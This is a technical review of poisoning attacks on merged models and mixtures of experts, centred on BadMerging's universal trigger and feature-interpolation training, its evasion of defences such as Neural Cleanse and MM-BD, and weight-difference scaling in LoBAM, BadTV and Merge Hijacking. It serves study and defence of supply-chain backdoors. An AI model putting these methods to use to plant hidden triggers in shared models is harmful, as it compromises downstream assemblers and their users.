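# Poisoning merged models and mixtures of experts with limited knowledge of how they are built

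## How models are merged or routed, and what a contributor can know

Model merging and mixtures of experts are two ways to build a single neural network from parts that different people have trained. Merging adds or averages the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, of several models with the same architecture. A mixture of experts (MoE) keeps several networks separate inside one model, and a small extra network, the router, picks a few of them for each piece of text. Both methods are popular with people who work on open models because the parts are free to download and someone else has already paid to train them.

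Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of one such part. An attacker trains a model that does something useful and also something harmful, publishes it, and waits for others to build it into theirs. The contributor trains and publishes a part, and the assembler collects and combines the parts. A malicious contributor usually has no say in what the assembler does afterwards.

Much poisoning takes the form of a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger can be a patch of pixels pasted over a photograph. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a merged model that reads a speed limit sign with the patch on it as a stop sign. In a language model, the trigger can be a single word, such as "Magic", the example in *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). Without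 the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The usual measure of an attack is the attack success rate, the share of attack inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

Some poisoned parts have no trigger and are meant to make the finished model answer harmful requests from anyone. For these, researchers report a harmfulness score, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by a classifier.

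### Why people build from published parts

A laboratory trains a large general model at great cost and releases it. Other people fine-tune it, which means continuing its training briefly on their own data, and post the result on a site such as Hugging Face. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) searched that site for models compatible with T5-base, a small language model, and found 427 candidates. Each fine-tuned model needs its own storage and its own computer to run on. Training one model on all the tasks together would require everyone's data, which the owners often keep private.

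Merging avoids both problems and takes little computing power. The best-known tool is MergeKit, an open-source program that *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) credits with thousands of merged models. The user writes a short configuration file that names the models and the method. The program loads only the weights it needs at each step, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. One example in the paper merges Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the original models scored 71.4 and 73.4, and three of the four merged models scored 75.6. Merging remains popular, and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts over 160 merged derivatives of one widely used model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

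Merging improves models less dependably than the enthusiasm for it suggests. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four base models, gathered twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random selections of them. Only the oldest and simplest method reliably beat the base model, generally by less than one percent on average. An assembler therefore has good reason to look for strong component models, and an attacker would take advantage of this by advertising a high benchmark score to improve the chance of selection.

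Averaging also works poorly when the models have drifted far apart, which is one reason to put them behind a router instead. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Averaging models that had gone through the same long training gave an overall score of only 6.5. The mixture of experts scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 from retraining one model on everything. It was also easier to maintain, because upgrading one skill meant retraining only one expert and the router.

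### Adding weights together

Suppose the base model has weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and contributor $i$'s fine-tuned version of it has weights $\theta_i$. The difference $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}$ is that contributor's task vector, a term that Ilharco and colleagues introduced. It has one entry for every weight in the model and records how far, and in which direction, fine-tuning moved that weight. The assembler then computes

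$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \tau_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the merging coefficient, the number by which the assembler multiplies task vector $i$ before adding it. With a single contributor and a coefficient of 1, the formula simply gives back the contributor's model.

An invented example shows how the main methods differ. One weight is 1.00 in the base model, and three contributors' fine-tuning changes it by +0.50, −0.10 and +0.20. Task arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, multiplies every contributor's change by the same coefficient, chosen by testing values on held-out data, and adds the results to the base weight. With a coefficient of 0.3, the merged weight is 1.00 + 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.10 + 0.20) = 1.18, compared with 1.50 in the first contributor's model.

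TIES, introduced in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), is designed to stop the parts from interfering with one another. It sets the smallest changes to zero, by default keeping the largest fifth of each task vector. For each weight, it then compares the total size of the positive changes with that of the negative changes and picks the sign with the larger total. It averages only the changes with that sign and scales the result. If all three changes in the example survive the trimming, the positive total is 0.70 and the negative total is 0.10. The two positive changes average 0.35, so the merged weight is 1.35 at a coefficient of 1. If the other two contributors had both moved the weight by −0.30, the negative total would have been larger, at 0.60 to 0.50, and the first contributor's change would have been discarded.

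Other methods learn the coefficients. *AdaMerging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives each task vector, or each layer of each task vector, its own coefficient, and adjusts the coefficients until the merged model makes confident predictions on unlabelled examples. On eight image classification tasks, its average accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 69.1% for task arithmetic and 72.9% for TIES at their best settings, and 88.9% for a single model trained on all eight datasets. The learned coefficients depend on the other parts and on the assembler's own data, so a contributor cannot look them up in advance.

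Even fixed coefficients vary widely. Yang and colleagues found 0.3 best for both older methods and warn that a bad choice can do worse than plain averaging, which amounts to a coefficient of 1/N for N models. Hitit and colleagues settled on 1.0 for task arithmetic and 0.1 for TIES. A contributor who plans for one of these values may well have their model merged using another.

### Routing tokens to experts

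A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the feed-forward part with several parallel ones, called experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) set out the sparse form of this design, in which a layer may hold thousands of experts but runs only a handful for any one input. This allows a model to be larger without a matching increase in computation. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral, a model with 47 billion parameters that uses 13 billion of them for each token.

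The router does the choosing. In most current open models it is a single matrix $W$, which turns the token's internal vector $x$ into one score per expert, $s = Wx$, sometimes with a constant added. Top-k routing keeps the $k$ highest scores and ignores the rest. If $S$ is the set of chosen experts, the layer's output, in the form given by Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, is

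$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

where $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes and $g_i$ is its share of the result.

If four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and $k$ is 2, the token goes to the first two. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{1.5}$ about 4.48, their shares are 7.39/11.87 and 4.48/11.87, or roughly 0.62 and 0.38. Replacing the third and fourth experts with any other networks would not change this layer's output for this token.

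The router selects experts separately for every token at every layer. Mixtral has 32 layers, so a reply of 100 tokens involves 3,200 selections, and an expert that is not selected in one may be selected in the next.

Who trained the experts matters a good deal for security. In an upcycled mixture, the experts come from models that people fine-tuned separately, and the assembler adds a router afterwards. This approach is also called FrankenMoE or MoErging (from "merging" and "MoE"). *A Survey on Model MoErging* (Yadav, Raffel and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as one in which a scattered community trains the experts without central control or access to one another's data.

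*Branch-Train-MiX* is the standard recipe for building a mixture of experts from separately trained models. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) made three copies of Llama 2 7B and trained one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. In each layer, they used the feed-forward parts of these copies and of the original model as four experts, and averaged the attention parts and all the remaining weights. They then trained the combined model on 80 billion more tokens so that the router could learn to choose between experts and the averaged weights could adjust.

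Later systems train less at that last stage. Morrison and colleagues also average the shared weights that have diverged, but they train only the router afterward, on about 5% of the fine-tuning data. MergeKit can build a mixture without any training by setting the router from the model's activations on a few prompts.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in separating the contributors and is designed for organisations that cannot share their data. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of a public model. The assembler then joins the experts and builds the router without any joint training. The router's matrix has one row per expert, which that expert's owner trains, and the assembler stacks these rows.

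In each of these three research projects, a single team trained all the experts, but other mixtures do use models from outside contributors. *MoEvil* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2025) cites Dataloop AI, a company that has deployed mixtures built from open-source fine-tuned models, and MergeKit's ready-made pipeline.

In most of the famous MoE models, such as Mixtral and the MoE versions of Qwen3, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, one laboratory trains the experts and the router together. The word "expert" is slightly misleading here, since Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts in much the same pattern for biology abstracts as for philosophy papers. Outsiders don't supply experts to these models, so a malicious contributor can't poison one by submitting an expert. An attacker needs either access to the laboratory's training or white-box access to the finished model, which means being able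 to read and usually change all its weights, including the router's. If the weights are open, anyone can download the model, alter it and publish the altered copy.

### Dilution and selection

A poisoned part has to survive dilution, the weakening of its influence when the assembler scales it down or averages it with others. In the merging example above, a coefficient of 0.3 shrank the first contributor's change from 0.50 to 0.15, before anyone else's changes were added. Dilution is often enough to erase a backdoor. BadMerging (Zhang et al.) found that existing backdoor attacks that were effective against a single model succeeded less than 20% of the time after merging, which it attributes to small coefficients. A coefficient of 1 avoids the shrinking, but the other contributors' changes are still added to the same weights and may counteract the poisoned change.

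Upcycled mixtures also dilute a contributor's influence. Where the assembler averages the attention parts of four models, each contributes a quarter. The outputs of the chosen experts are then combined by weight, so a poisoned expert might have a weight of 0.38 against a healthy one's 0.62. The amount of dilution depends on the recipe. FlexOlmo's contributors leave the attention parts frozen, so there is nothing to average, while the long joint training in Branch-Train-MiX can change a contributor's weights after they are added to the mixture.

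With a router, the poisoned expert must also be selected before it can affect an output. Merging has no such step, because every contributor's model is combined into the one that produces every output. TIES may discard a contributor's changes to particular weights, but it does this once, during merging, and doesn't include or exclude a contributor's whole model for each input.

Selection is also much more abrupt than dilution. If the third expert in the four-expert example is poisoned, raising its score from 0.5 to 1.4 has no effect on the output. At 1.6, it replaces the second expert and contributes about 40% of the output.

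Kim and colleagues treat the two as separate problems and explain why the second is hard to solve from outside. The assembler normally trains the router on examples of the tasks the experts specialise in. A router trained on mathematics problems and computer code learns to send mathematics to the mathematics expert. Because its training includes no harmful requests, it hasn't learned where to send them, and a poisoned mathematics expert may never receive them. Some assemblers, such as Sukhbaatar and colleagues, add a load-balancing penalty that pushes the router to use all experts about equally. This keeps an expert from going entirely unused, but it doesn't direct the particular tokens an attacker needs to the poisoned expert.

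### What the attacker knows

How well a contributor can prepare for either obstacle depends on what they know about the finished model. The table shows what a contributor usually knows in each of the two designs. The last column names one attack per row, which either fits the usual case or assumes the contributor knows more.

| | Contributor to a merged model | Contributor to an upcycled mixture | Example |
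|---|---|---|---|
| Own part | Full control of data and training | Full control of data and training | SMOKE, by Chen and colleagues, works through a single part |
| Base model | Knows it, cannot change it | Knows it, cannot change it | RogueMerge, by Zhang and colleagues, simulates merges on top of it |
| Other parts | Unknown | Unknown | MergeBackdoor assumes more: according to Chen and colleagues, its attacker controls every part |
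| Merging method and coefficients | Unknown | Unknown, where the assembler averages shared layers | BadMerging, by Zhang and colleagues, aims to work at any coefficient |
| Router design | No router | Unknown, beyond the fact that feed-forward parts become experts | MoEvil, by Kim and colleagues |
| Router weights | No router | No access | BadMoE assumes more: according to Kim and colleagues, it needs access to the mixture's training |

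Besides their own part, contributors can be sure only of the base model. The common merging methods only work on models that started from the same weights, so anyone who fine-tunes a popular base knows that an assembler who merges their model will use the same base.

"Unknown" is also a little too strong for some of the other entries. A contributor cannot see the coefficient a particular assembler will choose, but the general formula is public, MergeKit documents its methods, and papers report the values that worked for them, so the attacker has a good idea of the likely range. The contributor may also know something about the other models in the merge. Besides the anonymous upload, Zhang and colleagues consider a group of companies that agree to pool their models, and a dishonest member would at least know who the partners were.

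Router design is harder to guess because it is less standardized. The survey by Yadav and colleagues covers systems that choose an expert once per token, once per query or once for a whole task. The data used to train the router may come from the contributors, from the assembler's target task or from a general collection, and some systems train no router. In a few designs, contributors supply part of the router. PHATGOOSE, one of the systems in the survey, has each contributor train a small gate that the assembler later uses for routing, and FlexOlmo's contributors supply their own row of the router matrix. A malicious contributor to such a system would directly influence how often the router picks their expert, which the table's usual case rules out.

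This differs from federated learning, an older and better-studied method in which many parties also train on private data and somebody combines the results. Shi and colleagues describe it as training one model by collecting synchronized updates from all participants in repeated rounds. Each round starts from the current shared model, so every participant regularly receives a recent copy. An attacker among them can check whether earlier poison still works and send a corrected update.

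A contributor to a merged model or an upcycled mixture usually publishes once. They may never find out who downloaded their part or what it went into, and if the assembler keeps the finished model private, they can test it only by using it like any other customer. But they can work on the part for as long as they like before releasing it, and nobody expects an update in a standard form. Any number of assemblers can then use the same upload.

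## BadMerging: a backdoored image model that survives unknown merging coefficients

BadMerging (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a backdoor attack on merged image classifiers. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first study of backdoors in model merging, and later researchers use it as a baseline for attacks and defences. The attacker contributes a single model without knowing the merging coefficients, so the backdoor has to survive an unknown amount of dilution.

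### One image classifier among several

All the models in the study start from CLIP or a close relative of it, a type of model that learns from pairs of images and captions. CLIP has two parts. A visual encoder turns an image into a long list of numbers, known as its features. A text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. To classify a photograph, the user supplies some class names, and the model picks the name that best matches the image. The score of class $c_i$ for image $x$ is

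$$s_i = \langle V(x), T(c_i) \rangle$$

where $V$ is the visual encoder, $T$ is the text encoder, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Contributors who adapt CLIP to a task usually train only the visual encoder. According to earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, training the text encoder as well takes more computation, doesn't help, and makes the model worse at other tasks. Their models therefore share the same frozen text encoder, and much of BadMerging depends on the fact that a phrase such as "stop sign" has the same features in all of them.

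The attacker knows no more than a contributor to a merged model usually does, and has only the training data for one task and a copy of the public base model. The attacker wants the merged model to assign a chosen class to any image containing the trigger. On ordinary images, both the contributed model and the merged model must stay about as accurate as they would be without the backdoor.

Most of the experiments merge six models. The attacker's model classifies pictures of animals and everyday objects from either CIFAR100 or ImageNet100. The five honest models recognise cars, scenes, satellite images, German road signs and pet breeds.

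Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In an on-task attack, the target class belongs to the attacker's own task. For example, the contributor of a CIFAR100 model might make the merged model label every image containing the trigger as an aquarium fish. In an off-task attack, the target class belongs to another contributor's task, as when the contributor of a CIFAR100 model makes the merged model classify a speed limit sign as a stop sign. An assembler who noticed this mistake would have little reason to suspect the CIFAR100 model, because it wasn't trained to classify road signs.

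### Why an ordinary backdoor fades

BadNets, from 2017, is the classic backdoor attack. The attacker pastes a fixed patch onto some of the training images and labels them as the target class, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. On CIFAR100, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images before merging and 4.99% after merging with task arithmetic. Other established attacks did little better. The strongest, Dynamic Backdoor, which adjusts the trigger during training, succeeded on 20.88% after task arithmetic and 28.29% after AdaMerging, somewhat more than the "less than 20%" stated in the BadMerging paper's introduction.

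To see why, it helps to write the merged model with the attacker's part separated from the rest:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{honest}} + \lambda_a \tau_a$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{honest}}$ is the sum of everyone else's scaled task vectors, $\tau_a$ is the attacker's task vector and $\lambda_a$ is its merging coefficient. Ordinary backdoor training makes the trigger work on the attacker's own model, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1, but task arithmetic normally uses about 0.3.

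Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of triggered images from merged models with different values of the coefficient $\lambda_a$. When $\lambda_a$ was 1, the features formed a tight cluster, which the model labelled as the target class. When it was 0, they were scattered according to what the images actually showed. As $\lambda_a$ rose from 0 to 1, each image's features moved gradually towards the cluster.

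To illustrate the problem, suppose the feature has only one dimension and the model assigns the target class when the feature is above 0. A triggered image has a feature of −1 when the coefficient is 0, because nothing in the model responds to the trigger, and of +1 when the coefficient is 1. If the feature changes linearly with the coefficient, then at a coefficient of 0.3 it is −1 + 0.3 × 2 = −0.4. This is below 0, so the attack fails. The backdoor works only if the coefficient exceeds 0.5.

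Other research supports the straight line as an approximation. In *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) interpolated the weights of pairs of models fine-tuned from the same starting point on different tasks. At each layer, the resulting model's features were often close to the same interpolation of the two fine-tuned models' features.

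Zhu and colleagues later derived a limit on how far the features can stray from the line. For a model that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from weights $\theta_1$ to weights $\theta_2$,

$$\text{deviation} \le \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\, H\, \lVert \theta_2 - \theta_1 \rVert^2$$

where $H$ is the largest curvature along the way, meaning how sharply the features bend as the weights change. The deviation is zero at both ends and can be largest halfway. It also grows with the square of the distance between the two models, so the approximation is safer for lightly fine-tuned models than for heavily fine-tuned ones.

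### A trigger that already works on the base model

BadMerging solves this by putting both ends of the line on the target side. If the feature in the example starts at +0.2 instead of −1 and still ends at +1, it is at 0.44 when the coefficient is 0.3. It stays above zero for every coefficient between 0 and 1, so the attacker no longer needs to know the coefficient.

At a coefficient of 0, the attacker's model has no influence, so the attack can rely only on the trigger. In the first stage, the attacker therefore searches for a pattern of pixels that makes an unpoisoned model misclassify images. Researchers already knew such patterns as adversarial patches. They exploit weaknesses that a network acquires in normal training, and a single pattern can work on almost any image, which is why Zhang and colleagues call theirs a universal trigger. Their on-task trigger covers 1% of the image.

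The attacker would ideally design the trigger on the base model plus all the honest contributions, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{honest}}$, but those contributions are unknown, so the attacker uses the base model alone. Zhang and colleagues justify this by comparing the directions of the task vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between task vectors for different tasks it averaged 0.042, an angle of about 88 degrees. Training on cars or satellite images changes the weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the changes for CIFAR100, so the honest contributions should barely affect a trigger designed for CIFAR100 classes.

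Perpendicular weight changes can still interfere in a network, because its output isn't a simple sum of its weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the argument. They designed the trigger on the base model, merged honest models without the attacker's, and tried the trigger on the result. It succeeded on 96.44% of images under task arithmetic and on between 95.88% and 98.25% under three other merging methods. When they repeated the full attack with an attacker who knew the honest task vectors, its success rate rose only from 98.14% to 100%.

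Even with a trigger this effective, the attacker still needs to poison the model. The merge in an on-task attack includes the attacker's own CIFAR100 model. When that model had no backdoor, the trigger succeeded on only 18.2% of images after task arithmetic, and on 0.45% when tested on the contributed model alone. Fine-tuning on CIFAR100 had made the model so much better at those classes that the trigger no longer worked on it. The attacker therefore has to train the contributed model in a way that keeps it vulnerable to the trigger.

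### Training the backdoor on interpolated features

The second stage is the training of the contributed model. It has two aims, to label clean images correctly and to label triggered images as the target class. An ordinary backdoor pursues the second aim using only the features from the contributed model itself. BadMerging mixes those features with the base model's:

$$F = p\, V_a(x \oplus t) + (1-p)\, V_{\text{base}}(x \oplus t)$$

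$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \text{CE}\big(\big[\langle F, T(c_1)\rangle, \ldots, \langle F, T(c_k)\rangle\big],\ c\big)$$

Here $x \oplus t$ is image $x$ with trigger $t$ pasted onto it, $V_a$ is the visual encoder that the attacker is training, $V_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's unchanged encoder, and $c$ is the target class among the task's $k$ classes. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty in classification, which is small when the target class scores well above the others. Zhang and colleagues call the result the feature-interpolation loss.

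The fraction $p$ stands in for the unknown coefficient. Training draws a new random $p$ at each step, and a value of 0.3 gives roughly the features that a model merged with a coefficient of 0.3 would produce. The attacker can therefore train for many possible merges without carrying out any of them.

Zhang and colleagues say that this is necessary because the boundary of the target class is curved, so a triggered image can be on the correct side at both ends and on the wrong side in between. That explanation isn't quite right for the mixed features in the formula, because CLIP's scores are linear in the features. If the target class has the highest score at both ends, it also has the highest score everywhere on the straight line between them. The failures in the middle must come from images that were already on the wrong side at one end, or from merged models whose real features leave the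 straight line.

The feature-interpolation loss can help with both. Suppose the trigger falls slightly short on one image, so that its feature is −0.2 in the base model, and ordinary backdoor training has moved it to +0.4 in the contributed model. At a coefficient of 0.3 the mixture is −0.14 + 0.12 = −0.02, and the attack fails. Ordinary training does little to raise the feature further, since the contributed model already gives the label the attacker wants. The feature-interpolation loss penalises the −0.02, so training continues to raise the contributed model's feature. If that feature reaches +1, the mixture becomes +0.16 and the attack succeeds. The extra margin also allows for some bending of the real path.

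The table shows attack success rates for CIFAR100, in percent. RegMean is a merging method that chooses coefficients to keep each layer's output close to those of the original models. Surgery adds a small correction module to a model merged with AdaMerging.

| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 4.99 | 1.98 | 1.2 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
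| Dynamic Backdoor | 100 | 20.88 | 12.89 | 5.44 | 28.29 | 15.98 |
| BadMerging, universal trigger only | 0.45 | 18.2 | 52.27 | 42.17 | 23.22 | 11.47 |
| BadMerging, interpolated training only | 100 | 21.76 | 5.24 | 2.9 | 7.85 | 2.39 |
| BadMerging, both | 100 | 98.14 | 99.26 | 96.71 | 99.48 | 99.15 |

Under task arithmetic, the universal trigger alone reaches an attack success rate of 18.2%, the interpolated training alone reaches 21.76%, and the two together reach 98.14%. The combination achieves far more than the sum because each part improves the attack at only one end of the range between the base model and the backdoored model. Results for other merging methods fit this explanation. The trigger alone does best under TIES and RegMean, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to those methods producing models closer to the base model, where the trigger was designed to work. The interpolated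 training alone does worst under RegMean and Surgery.

The poisoned part barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. With task arithmetic, the merged model averages 76.39% across the six tasks with the poisoned part and 76.51% with a clean one, compared with 59.09% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

### Attacking someone else's task

An off-task attacker faces a harder problem, because they have neither the images nor the full list of classes for the task they want to disrupt. In the main experiment, the attacker contributes a CIFAR100 model and targets "Acura RL", one of the 196 kinds of car in the Cars196 dataset. Someone else contributes the Cars196 model.

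The attacker still has to know the target class's name and what the class looks like. Because all contributors use the same text encoder, the name gives the attacker the exact features that every merged model will associate with the class. For its appearance, Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has a few reference images. The attacker doesn't need to know the other 195 car classes or whether the assembler will include a car model, though the attack has no target if no task in the merge contains the class.

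For the missing class names, the attacker substitutes unrelated words, which Zhang and colleagues call shadow classes. If a trigger makes an image match "Acura RL" better than a large number of random words, it will probably also match "Acura RL" better than the names of other cars. The missing images are harder to replace. The reference pictures already show an Acura RL, so a model labels them correctly without a trigger, which makes them of little use for testing one. The attacker therefore crops and slightly alters them until the base model misclassifies them. The trigger then has to make the model assign them to the target class again.

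With these substitutes, the attack succeeded on 96.28% of the images in Cars196 under task arithmetic, and on between 89.21% and 95.03% under the other four methods. BadNets succeeded on 1.41%. The same CIFAR100 contributor could also target the stop sign class in the road sign task (99.06%) or the Bengal cat class in the pet task (99.19%). The backdoor still worked when the target class appeared alongside different classes. Zhang and colleagues built four new tasks by mixing "Acura RL" with classes from other datasets, and the success rate stayed between 95.77% and 97.55%.

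The shadow classes also help keep the attack hidden. Without them, the attacker has nothing to compare against and has to push triggered images towards the target class as hard as possible. This also gave high success rates for "Acura RL", but it lowered the merged model's ordinary accuracy by an average of 3.43 percentage points, compared with 0.04 points when shadow classes were used.

Similar classes are harder. Another car, the Acura Integra Type R, gave 86.82%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the small number of reference images and the similarity of the classes in Cars196.

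### How far the result holds

The on-task attack became less effective as more tasks were merged, succeeding on 100% of images with two tasks, 99.89% with four, 98.14% with six and 92.52% with eight. Task arithmetic uses a coefficient of 0.3 however many models there are, so adding models didn't shrink the attacker's share. The decline must come from the other contributors' changes, which are close to perpendicular but add up. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as unaffected by the number of tasks, which is generous given that success fell by almost six points between six and eight tasks. They didn't test more than eight. The off-task attack declined more slowly, from 97.22% to 93.78%.

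Model size also matters. The main experiments use ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP's visual encoder. On the much larger ViT-L/14, the on-task attack still reached 94.53% under task arithmetic and more than 98% under the other methods. The off-task attack fell to 88.35% under task arithmetic and 78.97% under RegMean. The interpolated loss mattered most on this model, where an ordinary backdoor loss combined with the universal trigger didn't reach satisfactory rates.

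Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger network is inherently harder to fool. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, also found ViT-L/14 more resistant, but suggest tile size as the reason. These networks cut an image into square tiles, and the 22-pixel-wide trigger fits inside one 32-pixel tile of ViT-B/32 but not inside a 14-pixel tile of ViT-L/14. However, the trigger doesn't fit inside the 16-pixel tiles of ViT-B/16 either, and Zhang and colleagues still reached 99.19% on that network with the on-task attack, so network size seems the better guess.

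Pawlak and colleagues also repeated the main comparison independently. With models for six different tasks, BadMerging succeeded on 99.92% of CIFAR100 images and BadNets on 2.04%. This confirms that ordinary backdoors fade when models are merged and that BadMerging's remedy works.

When all the contributors have trained on the same task, as when people average several versions of a classifier to gain accuracy, the task vectors are far from perpendicular. Pawlak and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.55 between them. The base model no longer resembles the merge of the honest models, which have all learned the classes the attacker wants to confuse. Zhang and colleagues' attacker therefore trains a clean model on the task and uses it as the stand-in for that merge. They report success rates above 90% throughout.

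When Pawlak and colleagues repeated the experiment, BadMerging succeeded much less often on CIFAR100. It worked on 34.94% of images with six models and 27.29% with ten, compared with 96.95% and 84.01% on ImageNet100. The set-ups may differ in an important way. Pawlak and colleagues describe the trigger as designed against the base model, which Zhang and colleagues use as a stand-in only for merges of different tasks. Pawlak and colleagues also averaged over five target classes, and their CIFAR100 results varied widely. The attack is evidently less dependable when the merged models are for a single task, but an assembler still can't count on being safe.

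BadMerging's trigger can succeed even without the poisoned weights. Pawlak and colleagues call a trigger inherent if it exploits a weakness in the base model, and injected if it is an arbitrary pattern that works only because someone trained a model to respond to it. BadMerging's trigger is inherent. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, a trigger for a class in Cars196 succeeded on 79.31% of images against the separate Cars196 model, which the attacker had not touched. Merging in the poisoned CIFAR100 model raised this to 98.42%. Finding and discarding the poisoned model would therefore not have made the system safe from the trigger. The success rate after merging also overstates how much the poisoned model adds, especially for off-task attacks.

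### The defences Zhang and colleagues tried

Zhang and colleagues tested four existing defences, none of which was designed for merging. Two of them, Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, inspect a model for signs of a backdoor, and both missed it in the contributed model before merging and in the merged models. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and reports a backdoor if one class stands out with an anomaly index above 2. The poisoned merged models scored between 0.89 and 1.78, and a clean one scored as high as 1.48. MM-BD looks for a class that the model can be made to favour by an unusually large margin, and counts a p-value below 0.05 as a backdoor. The poisoned merged models had p-values between 0.34 and 0.71, and the lowest value among all the merged models, 0.28, came from a clean one.

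This is probably because both tools rely on the assumption that all classes in a clean model are about equally easy to reach, and that a backdoor makes one of them unusually easy. BadMerging exploits a weakness in CLIP itself that lets an attacker find a small working pattern for almost any class, so the target class barely stands out from the rest.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that contribute little to normal performance, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them. Zhang and colleagues favoured the defender by assuming the defender already knew the model was poisoned. They pruned the contributed models until accuracy fell below 50%, by which point the attack success rate had dropped by only 0.5 points for CIFAR100 and 1 point for ImageNet100. Pruning the merged models instead lowered it by about 11 points for CIFAR100 and 0.7 points for ImageNet100. The trigger evidently works through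 neurons that the model also needs for ordinary images, so pruning ruins normal performance before it removes the backdoor.

Scale-Up screens the images instead of the model. It alters each incoming image and checks how the prediction changes, because predictions for triggered images tend to change differently from those for clean ones. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of clean images would be rejected. Between 27% and 61% of triggered images still passed, 43.5% on average, because the two groups overlap too much for the filter to separate them. Scale-Up is a weak defence, but it still stopped more than half of the triggered images on average.

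The trigger in these tests is a visible square, and *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) points out that defenders can look for such patches. Zhang and colleagues also tried a pattern too faint to see. It succeeded on 94.52% of images under task arithmetic, compared with 13.48% for the best of three earlier attacks with invisible triggers.

BadMerging concluded that existing defences fail, which was fair in 2024 but is now out of date. Zhu and colleagues reduced the attack's success on Cars196 from 98.42% to 0.49% with a defence made for merged models, though average accuracy fell by about five points. Other researchers have tried subtracting a known backdoor's weight changes from the merged model, or using merging itself as a defence, since it removes ordinary backdoors so well.

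### What depends on the shared text encoder

Zhang and colleagues expected their two stages to work for text generation as well, but left that to future work. Ordinary backdoors also fade when language models are merged. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) planted a BadNets backdoor in a version of Meta's language model Llama-3-8B, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% after merging with two other models.

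The remedy is harder to transfer to language models. In CLIP, the frozen text encoder gives each class a fixed position, and the model classifies an image with one comparison against those positions. This lets the attacker calculate the effect of a merge from two sets of image features. A language model has no fixed list of answers and produces its reply one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues argue in their later RogueMerge paper that a small error from merging can grow as the reply continues, because each token depends on the ones before it. Contributors also normally change the same network that produces the words, so nothing corresponds to the frozen text encoder.

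The distinction between on-task and off-task attacks matters less for language models. An attacker against CLIP needs the name of a class in the victim's task. Yuan and colleagues point out that an attacker against a language model can choose one fixed phrase as the output for every task, including other contributors' tasks, because all of them produce text.

Yuan and colleagues also adapted BadMerging to Llama-3-8B. The attack succeeded on 0% of inputs both before and after merging, and the contributed model's accuracy on its own task was only 54.6%. They conclude that the feature-interpolation loss doesn't suit models that generate text. Because the adapted training never produced a working backdoor, the experiment can't show whether one built on the same principle would survive a merge.

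## LoBAM, BadTV and Merge Hijacking: backdoors built from weight differences

BadMerging uses a specially designed trigger and training loss to keep a backdoor working after a merge. LoBAM, BadTV and Merge Hijacking instead use arithmetic on the weights. In each, the attacker isolates the weight change that carries the malicious behaviour, then enlarges or positions it so that enough remains after the assembler's scaling.

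The simplest way to isolate that change is to train two models from the same base, one on clean data and one on a poisoned version of the same data. Both learn the ordinary task, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share:

$$\delta = \theta_{\text{poisoned}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

Pawlak and colleagues call this difference a backdoor vector, because adding it to a model installs the backdoor and subtracting it weakens the attack.

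The attacker can then scale the malicious change separately. Suppose clean training moves one weight by +0.40 and poisoning moves it by a further +0.10. A merging coefficient of 0.3 reduces these changes to 0.12 and 0.03. If the attacker triples the malicious change to 0.30 before publishing the model, merging reduces it to 0.09, close to the original 0.10. The clean change still shrinks to 0.12, as it would for any other contributor.

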